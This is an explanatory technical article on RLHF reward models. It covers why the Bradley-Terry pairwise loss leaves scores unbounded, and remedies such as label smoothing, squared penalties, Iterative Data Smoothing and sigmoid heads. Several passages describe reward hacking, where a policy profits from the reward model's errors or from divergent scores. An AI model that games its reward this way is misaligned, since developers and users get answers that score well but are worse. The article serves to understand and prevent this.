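# Bounded scores from language-model reward models: why the pairwise preference loss leaves scores unbounded, and ways to confine them to a fixed interval

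## How a language model is trained to score answers

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, or score, that predicts how much people would like the answer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shapes the manner and tone of most chat assistants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Developers now also use newer methods, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but they still use RLHF for qualities that no program can check.

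The usual way of training a reward model doesn't limit the size of the scores or fix a zero point, so a score of 3 can be high for one prompt and low for another. Several lines of research therefore try to confine the scores to a fixed interval, usually from 0 to 1, or to make them match observed frequencies.

### The scoring head and the preference pairs

A language model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. Ordinarily a final "unembedding" layer converts the last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and attach a scoring head, a small output layer that multiplies the last hidden state h by learned weights w and adds a learned constant b:

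r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r is the raw score, which can be any real number. OpenAI built the 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Lambert's 2026 edition still gives a linear head on the last hidden state as the default.

The training data are pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so no pair compares answers to different prompts. Raters choose between answers instead of scoring them because a rater may be unable to tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and yet have no trouble picking the better of two (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers yields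 K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs.

### From a preference probability to a loss

To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, with r free to be any real number, and dividing top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives

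P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that maps any real number into the interval from 0 to 1. Its inverse is the logit, log(p/(1−p)). The score gap, the raw score of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, is thus the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first.

The same formula follows if we assume that the rater perceives the true score gap plus random noise, drawn from the bell-shaped logistic distribution, and prefers A whenever the perceived gap is positive. The probability that the rater prefers A is then exactly σ(r_A − r_B). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model in a similar way, as a special case of a broader family of models in which the scores themselves are uncertain. Under this interpretation, the size of the rater's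 noise sets the unit of the scores.

The loss is then a matter of maximum likelihood: choose the reward model under which the recorded preferences are most probable. If the preferences are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(Δ) over all pairs, with Δ for the score gap. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. For a single pair that leaves the pairwise loss:

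L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

Both forms are common, and Lambert shows step by step that they are equivalent. He also points out that the logarithm must be taken before averaging over pairs, because maximising the average probability is a different problem. The whole procedure is logistic regression on differences of scores.

Training lowers the loss by following its gradient. For parameters θ the gradient on one pair is

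−(1 − σ(Δ)) × (gradient of r_preferred − gradient of r_rejected)

so each step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a force of 1 − σ(Δ). Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives this formula correctly but adds that the force is greatest when the two scores are similar. It is greatest when the model has the pair the wrong way round, as a few values show.

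| Score gap Δ | Preference probability σ(Δ) | Pairwise loss | Force 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient of the loss shrinks as the gap between the two scores widens, but it never reaches zero at any finite gap. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores slightly further apart even when the model already orders the pair correctly.

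The pairwise loss is a problem for bounded scores because on some data it has no finite minimiser, so any set of scores can be improved by larger ones. This is often confused with two other claims about boundedness, neither of which implies it. The first is that the loss is never below 0 and has no upper limit, so a pair in the wrong order by 100 points has a loss of about 100. That is harmless in itself, since squared error has the same range and nobody worries that it drives predictions to infinity. The second is that the sigmoid bounds the preference probability. It doesn't bound the scores, because raw scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability as raw scores of 1003 and 1001.

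### What the loss leaves open, and what it fixes

If one reward model gives two answers to the same prompt raw scores of 3 and 1, and a second gives them 1 and −1, the gap is 2 for both models. Both therefore have the same preference probability, 0.88, and the same loss, 0.127, so comparisons between these answers can't favour one model over the other, no matter how many raters make them. Zhao states the general result that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to every score leaves all preference probabilities unchanged, because c(x) appears in both scores and cancels.

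In other applications of the Bradley-Terry model, this freedom amounts to a single number, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) removes by requiring the scores of all items to sum to zero. A reward model has a separate free constant for each prompt, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The constant b in the scoring head, for example, cancels from every gap, so the pairwise loss gives it no gradient. OpenAI used a constant like this to shift InstructGPT's reward model until human-written demonstrations had an average score of 0. That shift fixes one number for the whole model, but the offsets between prompts still depend on the network's starting weights and how it generalises.

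The scale of the scores is not arbitrary, though it is often said to be. Doubling (3, 1) to (6, 2) doubles the gap, and the loss on a correctly ordered pair falls from 0.127 to 0.018. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that if a Bradley-Terry score fits the preference odds, it is unique up to an additive constant, so the scores cannot also be rescaled freely.

What holds the scale in place is disagreement among raters. Suppose three raters out of four prefer A to B. The average loss over the four labels is

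0.75 × log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + 0.25 × log(1 + e^Δ)

and it is smallest where σ(Δ) = 0.75, which means a gap of log 3, or about 1.10. There the loss is 0.562. Halve the gap and it rises to 0.593; double it and it rises to 0.655, since the dissenting rater's label becomes very expensive. Had all four raters preferred A, the second term would vanish and every increase in the gap would lower the loss.

The raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, raters would split about 84 to 16 on each, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.6. In practice, disagreement limits the scores less than this suggests, because a typical preference dataset holds only one label per pair. Disagreement then shows up only if the network treats similar pairs alike, and a large enough network can instead memorise each label. Lambert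 reports that practitioners usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, so the final scores depend partly on when training stopped, as well as on the raters' judgements.

### Training the policy on the scores

The language model that learns from the scores is the policy, written π. It starts as a copy of a reference model, π_ref, generally the model that developers have already taught to follow instructions. If it simply pursued the highest score it would soon leave the territory in which the reward model had seen any data, and would profit from the reward model's errors while the true quality of its answers stalled or fell. The name for this is reward hacking. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a charge for diverging from the reference model, with a weight β:

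maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give.

This problem has an exact solution, which both Zhao and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) set out. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each possible answer as an unknown, subject to the condition that the probabilities sum to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition, setting the derivative for each answer to zero gives

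r(x, y) − β × (log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + 1) + λ = 0

Everything except r and the log ratio is the same for every answer, so the log ratio must equal r/β plus a constant. Exponentiating yields the optimal policy:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model, and as β approaches 0 the policy piles all its probability on the top-scoring answers. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since it sums over every possible text, and so developers approach the optimum by trial and adjustment, with algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

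If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β is 1, scores of (3, 1) lead to a policy that chooses the first answer 88% of the time. Scores of (1, −1) lead to the same 88%, because Z(x) cancels any constant added to all scores for a prompt. Scores of (6, 2) raise the figure to 98%, but doubling β as well brings it back to 88%. The remark about scale is therefore partly true, since a developer who tunes β by hand can undo any rescaling of the scores, although the pairwise loss has no such parameter to adjust.

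### Calibration, and the uses of a bounded score

A sigmoid maps a raw score to a value between 0 and 1, but two reward models that fit the preference data equally well can then give the same answer very different scores. Raw scores of (3, 1) become 0.95 and 0.73, while (1, −1) become 0.73 and 0.27, so the second answer appears good under the first model and bad under the second.

A score is calibrated when it matches an observed frequency. For example, of all the answers that receive 0.8, 80% are good, or win their comparison, depending on which event the score predicts. A score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated. However, a calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. If 60% of answers are good, a model that gives every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

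The Bradley-Terry probability σ(Δ) applies to a pair of answers. It can be calibrated, and one can check this by counting how often the favoured answer wins. Lambert's chapter at one point describes reward models as outputting the probability that a text is of high quality, which could lead readers to apply the probability to a single answer. Under the model, the sigmoid of one raw score is the probability of beating a hypothetical answer whose raw score is 0. The training data don't determine how good that hypothetical answer is, and it may be excellent for one prompt and terrible for the next. Roitman accordingly notes that the absolute value of such a score has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that routing decisions or safety gates may need an extra calibration step.

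Squashing also affects training, because the offset that the raters never determined no longer cancels and so alters the policy. In the two-answer example above, with β = 1, a policy trained on the sigmoids of (3, 1) would choose the first answer 56% of the time, and one trained on the sigmoids of (1, −1) would choose it 61% of the time.

None of this matters when a developer samples a dozen answers to one prompt and keeps the best, because that requires only their order. But a rule that blocks every answer below a certain score, as in a safety filter, requires the score to mean the same thing from prompt to prompt, and so does any comparison across prompts. Someone who keeps the top tenth of a mixed dataset by raw score may be selecting prompts with a high offset more than answers of high quality.

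If a helpfulness model's scores range from −10 to 10 and a safety model's from −1 to 1, their sum is very nearly the helpfulness score, whatever weight the developer meant to give to safety. Confining both models' scores to the same interval at least prevents one from dominating the sum just because its range is wider.

The remaining reason to bound scores is to keep training stable. The optimal policy depends on e^(r/β), so when β is 0.1, a score that is 5 points too high multiplies the answer's weight by e^50, about 5 × 10^21. Offsets don't change the optimum, but they can also make training less stable. *Direct Preference Optimization* observes that without a normalising term, the policy's gradient can have high variance. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) finds that training with the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss makes the lengths of the reward model's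 hidden states vary too much. It identifies this variation as the reason reward models tend to overfit their training pairs and diverge from the true preferences. The raw score is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so longer hidden states allow larger scores. Bounding the output afterwards would limit the final scores without shrinking the hidden states.

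## Why fitted scores can grow without limit: a three-answer example

When all raters agree on a pair, the pairwise loss does not limit its score gap. One such pair can distort the fitted scores even when a thousand other comparisons are fitted accurately. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows this with three answers to one prompt. Answer 1 has a true reward of 1, and answers 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they prefer answer 1 to either of the others with probability σ(1), about 0.73. They compare answers 1 and 2 a thousand times, and answers 1 and 3 once.

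Answers 2 and 3 never meet, so the total loss splits into one part for each gap. The thousand labels contain about 731 wins for answer 1 and 269 for answer 2. Their part of the loss is smallest at a gap of log(731/269), which is 1.00, and chance typically moves this estimate by only about 0.07. The other part consists of a single label. If answer 1 won, which happens with probability 0.73, that part is

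log(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ = r_1 − r_3

The loss keeps falling as Δ rises, so the fitted gap is plus infinity. If answer 3 won, which happens with probability 0.27, the sign in the exponent flips and the fitted gap is minus infinity, so neither outcome gives the true gap of 1.

A policy trained on the first outcome never gives answer 3, which does no harm in this example. A policy trained on the second always gives answer 3 and earns a true reward of 0 when it could have earned 1. The KL penalty can't prevent this, because an infinite score outweighs the penalty however large β is. A finite gap is nearly as bad. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability, β is 1, and answer 3 leads answer 1 by 10 points, the policy gives answer 3 in 99.99% of cases. Trained on the true rewards, it would give answer 1 in 58% of cases and each of the others in 21%.

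Theorem 2.2 of the same paper generalizes the example. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the expected loss of the fitted scores on fresh comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. The true rewards are again 1, 0 and 0, and the fit holds one score at 0 to remove the free constant. Each comparison sets answer 1 against answer 2 with probability 1 − 1/n and against answer 3 with probability 1/n. Answer 3 appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 0.36, and wins that comparison with probability above 0.26, so the probability that both happen is just over 0.09.

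The theorem holds only if the rare pair becomes rarer as the dataset grows and training runs all the way to the minimum. Under a fixed distribution of comparisons, the fitted scores would converge to the true rewards. With 1,000 comparisons and a gap of 10 in the wrong direction, the excess loss on fresh comparisons is only about 0.007, because the badly fitted pair turns up once in a thousand. The policy gets worse much sooner, since any positive lead ranks answer 3 above answer 1. With more rare answers, such a misranking becomes almost certain. If ten of them are each compared with answer 1 once, the chance that at least one wins is 96%.

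### When a finite fit exists

Lester Ford published the general condition in 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000) describe it in terms of sports teams in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. All the fitted strengths are finite exactly when there is no way to divide the teams into two groups so that one group won every game between them. One way to check this is to draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every game. The fit is finite if the arrows lead, directly or through other teams, from every team to every other.

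In complete separation, some set of scores ranks the winner above the loser in every comparison, and scaling those scores up drives the loss toward zero. In quasi-complete separation, some results contradict each other, but the answers can still be split into two groups where every comparison between the groups goes the same way. Some score gaps then grow without limit while the loss stays above zero. In overlap, no such split exists and every gap is finite. The three-answer example is quasi-completely separated because answers 1 and 2 have each beaten the other, but only one comparison connects them with answer 3. If instead 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, the data overlap and the fit gives all three the same score.

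Butler and Whelan advise finding the infinite gaps first, setting those games aside, and fitting only the rest. They add that when a fitting routine reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates don't exist.

A league in which everyone plays many rivals generally satisfies Ford's condition. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, report that it holds with high probability as the number of competitors grows, provided the comparisons connect them well. In preference data for reward models, by contrast, most answers appear in one pair with one label, so each pair is like a league of two teams that have played once. Ranking several answers doesn't help either. Each ranking, taken alone, is completely separated because it contains no cycles and its top answer wins every comparison.

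A reward model doesn't have a free score for each answer, however, because the same network computes all of them. For a scoring head on fixed hidden states, separation means that some weights w satisfy

w · (h_preferred − h_rejected) > 0 for every training pair

If w scores the preferred answer higher in every pair, multiplying w by any number above 1 lowers the loss. When similar pairs have contradictory labels, there may be no such w, and the fit is then finite. But a model with enough parameters can nearly always find one. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear model with more features than training examples. The examples are then almost surely separable, even if many labels are pure noise. Under gradient descent, the length of w grows without limit, while its direction converges to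 the one that maximises the smallest gap. The paper's theorems don't cover deep networks, but a network that has memorised every label can also keep lowering its loss, because enlarging its scoring head's weights widens every gap.

### How fast the gap grows

The divergence is slow. Take one pair, treat its gap Δ as the only parameter, and let training follow the gradient in small steps. The gap then grows at a rate equal to the force 1 − σ(Δ):

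dΔ/dt = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

Multiplying out gives (1 + e^Δ) dΔ = dt, and integrating from a gap of 0 at time 0 gives

Δ + e^Δ = t + 1

For large t, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, so Δ is close to log t. Each doubling of training time adds about 0.69 to the gap.

| Score gap Δ | Pairwise loss | Training time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 22,035 |

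Roitman describes the fading force as a form of hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. The fading force also makes growth in the gap hard to detect from the loss. As the gap grows from 5 to 10, the loss falls by less than 0.007, while the odds that the model assigns to the preferred answer rise from about 150 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1.

In a real scoring head, the size of the update also depends on the hidden states. The gradient with respect to w is proportional to h_preferred − h_rejected, so a pair with distant hidden states gets a larger update than a pair with close ones, even when the score gap is the same. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) treats this as a bias in the loss and proposes a normalisation, NormBT, to correct it. The usual optimisers also affect how fast the score gap grows. Adam, for example, divides each gradient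 by its recent size, so it can keep widening the gap after plain gradient descent has almost stopped.

Since the gap has no final value, its size when training ends depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. Early stopping therefore gives finite scores. Wu and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the model's probabilities also approach the true ones as the data grow, whereas training to convergence gives an unbounded expected loss and a calibration error that doesn't go away. However, the stopping time in the proof depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice. Early stopping also acts roughly like a squared penalty on the weights, with a strength that nobody chose explicitly. When Wu and colleagues match each stopping time with a suitable penalty strength, the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle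 between them is at most 45 degrees.

Zhu and colleagues explain why even a very short training run can work well. If all scores start equal, one gradient step makes each score proportional to the answer's wins minus its losses. In the unlucky version of the example, answer 1 has about 461 net wins, answer 3 has 1, and answer 2 has −462. Answer 1, the best answer, therefore scores highest even though it lost to answer 3. Answer 3 overtakes it only if training continues long enough.

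Large gaps occur in practice. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained linear scoring heads on the fixed hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The average gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. Read as log-odds, a gap of 10 predicts one error in 22,000 comparisons, but the heads misordered 18% to 26% of test pairs. The test labels came from another reward model, and the gaps may vary widely between pairs. Even so, gaps of this size are hard to interpret as accurate log-odds.

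The same divergence appears when developers fit a policy directly to preference pairs, which is the problem that Identity Preference Optimization addresses.

### Making the optimum finite

Label smoothing treats each recorded preference as slightly doubtful. With a smoothing level ε, the preferred answer counts as the winner with weight 1 − ε and as the loser with weight ε. The loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ

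*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) derives the right-hand side, which is the ordinary pairwise loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. This sum is smallest where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so the best gap is log((1 − ε)/ε). With 10% smoothing that is log 9, or about 2.2, and with 1% it is about 4.6. Some software instead spreads ε over both outcomes, including the correct one, so a 10% setting gives log 19, or about 2.9.

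Smoothing doesn't confine the scores to an interval. If raters compare nine answers only in a chain, each with the next, the optimal gaps add up and the scores span 17.6 points. Smoothing also doesn't correct a misleading label. In the unlucky three-answer case, with 10% smoothing, answer 3 still scores 2.2 points above answer 1, and a policy with β = 1 and equal reference probabilities still chooses answer 3 86% of the time. Smoothing also shrinks the gap between answers 1 and 2 from 1.00 to 0.78, even though a thousand labels had measured it correctly.

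The experimental evidence for smoothing is nevertheless encouraging. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a scoring head for generated music, first on machine-made labels until convergence and then on real preferences. Without smoothing, the first stage made the head so overconfident that its loss on real preferences could start above 1.2, whereas random guessing gives 0.693. Smoothing in the first stage raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% on musicality and from 71.0% to 74.0% on alignment. It also made the stopping point matter less, with accuracy staying within about a point of 75.3% whether the first stage stopped after 2,000 steps or 20,000. The researchers still stopped early, after 1.5 passes through the data.

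Wang and colleagues used 10% smoothing in a generative reward model, which reads two answers together and names the better one. They found smoothing critical to the model's performance, though they note that it has often worked poorly elsewhere in language-model training. Their result may not fully apply to a scoring head, because a model that reads both answers together doesn't have to give each answer its own score.

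*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) obtains a finite optimum in another way, by having the model predict a distribution over the preference probability and adding a KL penalty for departing from a prior. The paper proves that the loss on a single pair then has exactly one minimum, with the preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. It concludes that this prevents over-optimisation, meaning the drift of preference probabilities to 1. Preventing this drift is weaker than preventing reward hacking, because a policy can still exploit a moderate score gap that favours the worse answer.

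A more direct remedy is to charge for the size of the scores:

L = −log σ(Δ) + λ × (r_preferred² + r_rejected²)

For one isolated pair, the best scores are equal and opposite, so the penalty is λΔ²/2 and the penalized loss is smallest when 1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ. The gap Δ is then 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. Fang and colleagues note that a penalty like this guarantees a unique finite solution whatever the outcomes, and that it is equivalent to placing a prior on the scores and taking the most probable values.

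Whether a squared penalty can also correct the order depends on how often it applies to each answer. Suppose that in the unlucky example it applies once per answer, regardless of how many comparisons include that answer. The thousand labels then keep the gap between the scores of answers 1 and 2 close to 1, while only one label counters the penalty on answer 3. When the penalty is added to the sum of the losses, answer 1 gets the highest score if λ is above about 0.75. If the penalty applies at every comparison, as in the formula above, it grows with the amount of evidence, and answer 3 keeps the highest score at any λ. Most answers in a preference dataset appear only once or a few times, so they differ little in how much evidence supports their scores, and the penalty can do little to correct the order. A squared penalty also doesn't reliably stop reward hacking, and it failed to do so in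 the Preference as Reward experiments described below.

A similar-looking penalty, λ × (r_preferred + r_rejected)², only centres the scores. It is zero for scores of 1 and −1, and also for scores of 50 and −50, so it fixes the constant that the pairwise loss leaves free but does not limit the gap. Penalising the individual squares does both, since adding a common offset to centred scores increases the penalty. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) turns comparisons between attempts at the same software task into Bradley-Terry scores, with at most 20 comparisons for a group of eight attempts. In groups this small, one attempt may easily win every comparison, and its score would then diverge. The procedure therefore includes a squared penalty to keep the scores finite, and separately re-centres them after each iteration because later steps use only their relative values.

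### Iterative Data Smoothing

Label smoothing discounts every label by the same amount, although a label that many others support deserves more trust than an isolated one. Zhu and colleagues designed Iterative Data Smoothing to make that distinction. Each comparison i begins with its recorded label, y = 1 if the first answer won and y = 0 if it lost. In every pass through the data, the algorithm

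1. updates the reward model by gradient descent on the pairwise loss, using the current labels, with step size α;
2. moves each label towards the model's own prediction, replacing y with (1 − γ)y + γσ(Δ), where Δ is the first answer's score minus the second's and γ is a second step size.

In the three-answer example, a thousand labels bring the scores of answers 1 and 2 to their correct gap before the labels change much. The single label for answer 3 has only a weak effect on its score. If γ is large enough relative to that effect, the label fades before the score moves far, so answer 3 stays near its starting value of 0 while answer 1 rises to about 0.5.

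The paper also proves that the procedure has only one resting point, where all scores are equal, so its guarantee for well-measured pairs covers a limited stretch of training. That proof, however, gives all the comparisons of a pair one shared label. In the algorithm as published each comparison has its own, and training comes to rest wherever the labels match the model's predictions, which can happen at any gap. For an isolated pair with one label the gap is easy to find. Each small step moves the gap by α(y − σ(Δ)) and the label by −γ(y − σ(Δ)), so the two stay in proportion and Δ = (α/γ)(1 − y). At rest y equals σ(Δ), which gives

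1 − σ(Δ) = (γ/α) × Δ

This is the condition for the squared penalty, with λ = γ/α. For a pair with a thousand labels, the pull on the gap is a thousand times stronger than for a pair with one, and the effective penalty is a thousand times smaller. Iterative Data Smoothing thus behaves much like a penalty applied once per pair, however many labels the pair has.

In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers, ordinary training overfitted, while the test loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. Pessimistic estimation, which subtracts more from an answer's score the less often raters compared that answer, also overfitted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the scores were unbounded, since the theory behind pessimistic estimation assumes scores within a fixed range. They ran this simulation with only one random seed.

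They then trained reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A 6-billion-parameter reward model labeled the comparisons in place of human raters, so that its scores could serve as the true reward. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, whereas the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing kept falling. For each method, they used the reward model with the lowest validation loss to train a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO. The true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under Iterative Data Smoothing. Early stopping alone can't account for the difference, because the ordinary reward model was also taken from its best stopping point.

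On a second dataset, of summaries, test accuracy hardly dropped under ordinary training, yet the policies still ended with clearly different true rewards. The models were small by current standards, and the experimenters generated the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Human disagreement fits that model less neatly, and according to the paper, systematic bias in the labels, as well as noise, may contribute to overfitting and reward hacking.

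### What pairwise data can recover

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimizing the pairwise loss with unlimited data gives the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' actual preference probabilities, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair occurs. To test this, they built two sets of synthetic preferences with the same closest model, one that follows Bradley-Terry and one that violates it. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to that model's scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the set that follows Bradley-Terry and 6.6 for the set that violates it. More data brings the scores closer to those of the closest model, but no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences.

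With limited data, the bound on the error in the score gaps assumes that the scores lie within a fixed range, which excludes the divergent fits. The assumption matters because the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps. At a gap of 5, the lower-scored answer wins about once in 150 comparisons, and at a gap of 10, about once in 22,000. These rates are hard to distinguish in a dataset with one label per pair, so the difference between two large scores reflects the training procedure more than the raters' preferences.

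The bound also depends on connectivity, a measure of how tightly the compared pairs constrain score differences on the answers that matter at test time. In the Llama experiment, the head trained on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data, had an average gap of 10.8 and ordered 74.0% of test pairs correctly. The head trained on SHP, another preference dataset, had a smaller average gap of 8.8 but more than four times the connectivity, and ordered 78.4% correctly. The head trained on data from the same source as the test pairs did best, at 82.2%, with intermediate connectivity and the largest gaps.

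*ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that a reward model's scores can be compared only between answers or features that similar training comparisons connect. If raters compare code only with other code, the data give no basis for ranking a program's score against an essay's. Zhao likewise warns that the data do not fully determine a reward model's scores outside the cases they cover. Smoothing and penalties still produce a finite score in such cases, but its value comes from the penalty and from how the network generalises, not from any rater's judgement.

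## Putting a sigmoid inside the pairwise loss

Smoothing and penalties make the best score gap finite, but they don't hold every score inside a fixed interval. The most direct way to do that is to pass the scoring head's output through a sigmoid, s = σ(r), and apply the pairwise loss to the squashed scores:

L = −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected)

Every score now lies between 0 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this difference is the logarithm of the preference odds, so the odds can be at most e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1.

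### The cap on predicted preferences

However much better one answer is, this model can't predict that more than σ(1), or 73.1%, of raters will prefer it. It can't predict even a three-to-one split, which needs a score gap of 1.10. The loss on a pair stays between 0.313 and 1.313. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which compares several versions of the pairwise loss, lists the same two values for raw scores with gaps of 1 and −1. Raw scores can have larger gaps, so their loss can fall outside this range.

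A tanh head gives scores between −1 and 1, which limits the gap between two scores to 2 and the predicted preference probability to 88.1%. Tanh is otherwise a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, because tanh(r) = 2σ(2r) − 1.

Multiplying the score difference by a constant k widens the range of preference probabilities the model can predict. The probability becomes σ(k(s − t)), where s and t are the two squashed scores, so it can be at most σ(k). Predicting a 99% preference therefore requires a k of at least log 99, or about 4.6.

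| Multiplier k | Highest predictable preference | Lowest loss on a pair | Highest loss on a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4.6 | 99.0% | 0.010 | 4.610 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.000 |

For raw scores, the multiplier k is redundant because the network can absorb it by rescaling the weights of its scoring head. For bounded scores, choosing k means assuming a limit on how strong preferences can get. Learning k during training doesn't help when the raters are unanimous, because every increase in k then lowers the loss, so k grows without bound instead of the scores.

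The multiplier k has no obvious default. In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), a baseline for training simulated robots sets this kind of multiplier to 0.5 for tasks with a dexterous hand, 10 for swinging a pole upright on a cart, and 3 for all other tasks. For language models, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that one answer often strictly dominates another, which implies a very large range of rewards and hence a large k. The same paper explains that earlier bounds on how much data a policy needs grow exponentially with the range, which was a theoretical reason to prefer a small k. A bound proportional to e^R, for example, becomes about 8,100 times larger when the range R goes from 1 to 10. The paper's own algorithm has a bound that avoids the exponential, which weakens this reason for a narrow range.

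### A chain of five answers

The cap also affects moderate preferences, because their gaps add up. Suppose raters compare five answers in a chain, and each answer beats the next 75% of the time. Each neighbouring gap should be log 3, or 1.10, so the four gaps total 4.39. The odds multiply to 81 to 1, so the Bradley-Terry model implies that the first answer beats the last 98.8% of the time, even if nobody compared those two.

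With k = 1, a sigmoid head has to fit all four gaps into an interval of length 1. Even spacing gives the lowest loss, so neighbouring answers differ by 0.25 and the model predicts a 56% preference where the raters gave 75%. The average loss is 0.638, compared with 0.562 for an exact fit and 0.693 for guessing, so the model achieves only about 42% of the possible improvement over guessing. With k = 4.39, the fit is exact, at scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. A chain of ten answers with the same 75% preference between neighbours would need k = 9.89 for an exact fit.

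The scores preserve the order here because all the gaps are equal, but with unequal gaps they may not. Suppose raters prefer A to B 95% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. With k = 1, any increase in B's score raises the loss on the first pair more than it lowers the loss on the second. The best scores for A, B and C are therefore 1, 0 and 0, which lose the preference for B over C. The scores can fit both preferences exactly only if k is at least 3.35, the sum of log 19 and log 1.5.

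The fitted scores also don't measure how good an answer is. One unanimous pair drives the preferred answer to 1 and the rejected one to 0, even if both are excellent. A large k can have the opposite effect and leave much of the interval unused. At k = 10, the five-answer chain fills only 44% of the interval, so the top answer could score anything from 0.44 to 1 without changing the loss.

### Squashing after the loss

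The alternative is to train on raw scores as usual and apply the sigmoid only to the output. Writing s = σ(r_A) and t = σ(r_B), we can recover the raw scores as logits, r_A = log(s/(1 − s)) and r_B = log(t/(1 − t)). Then

e^(−(r_A − r_B)) = t(1 − s) / (s(1 − t))

Putting this into the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), and multiplying top and bottom by s(1 − t) gives

P(A preferred to B) = s(1 − t) / (s(1 − t) + t(1 − s)) = σ(logit(s) − logit(t))

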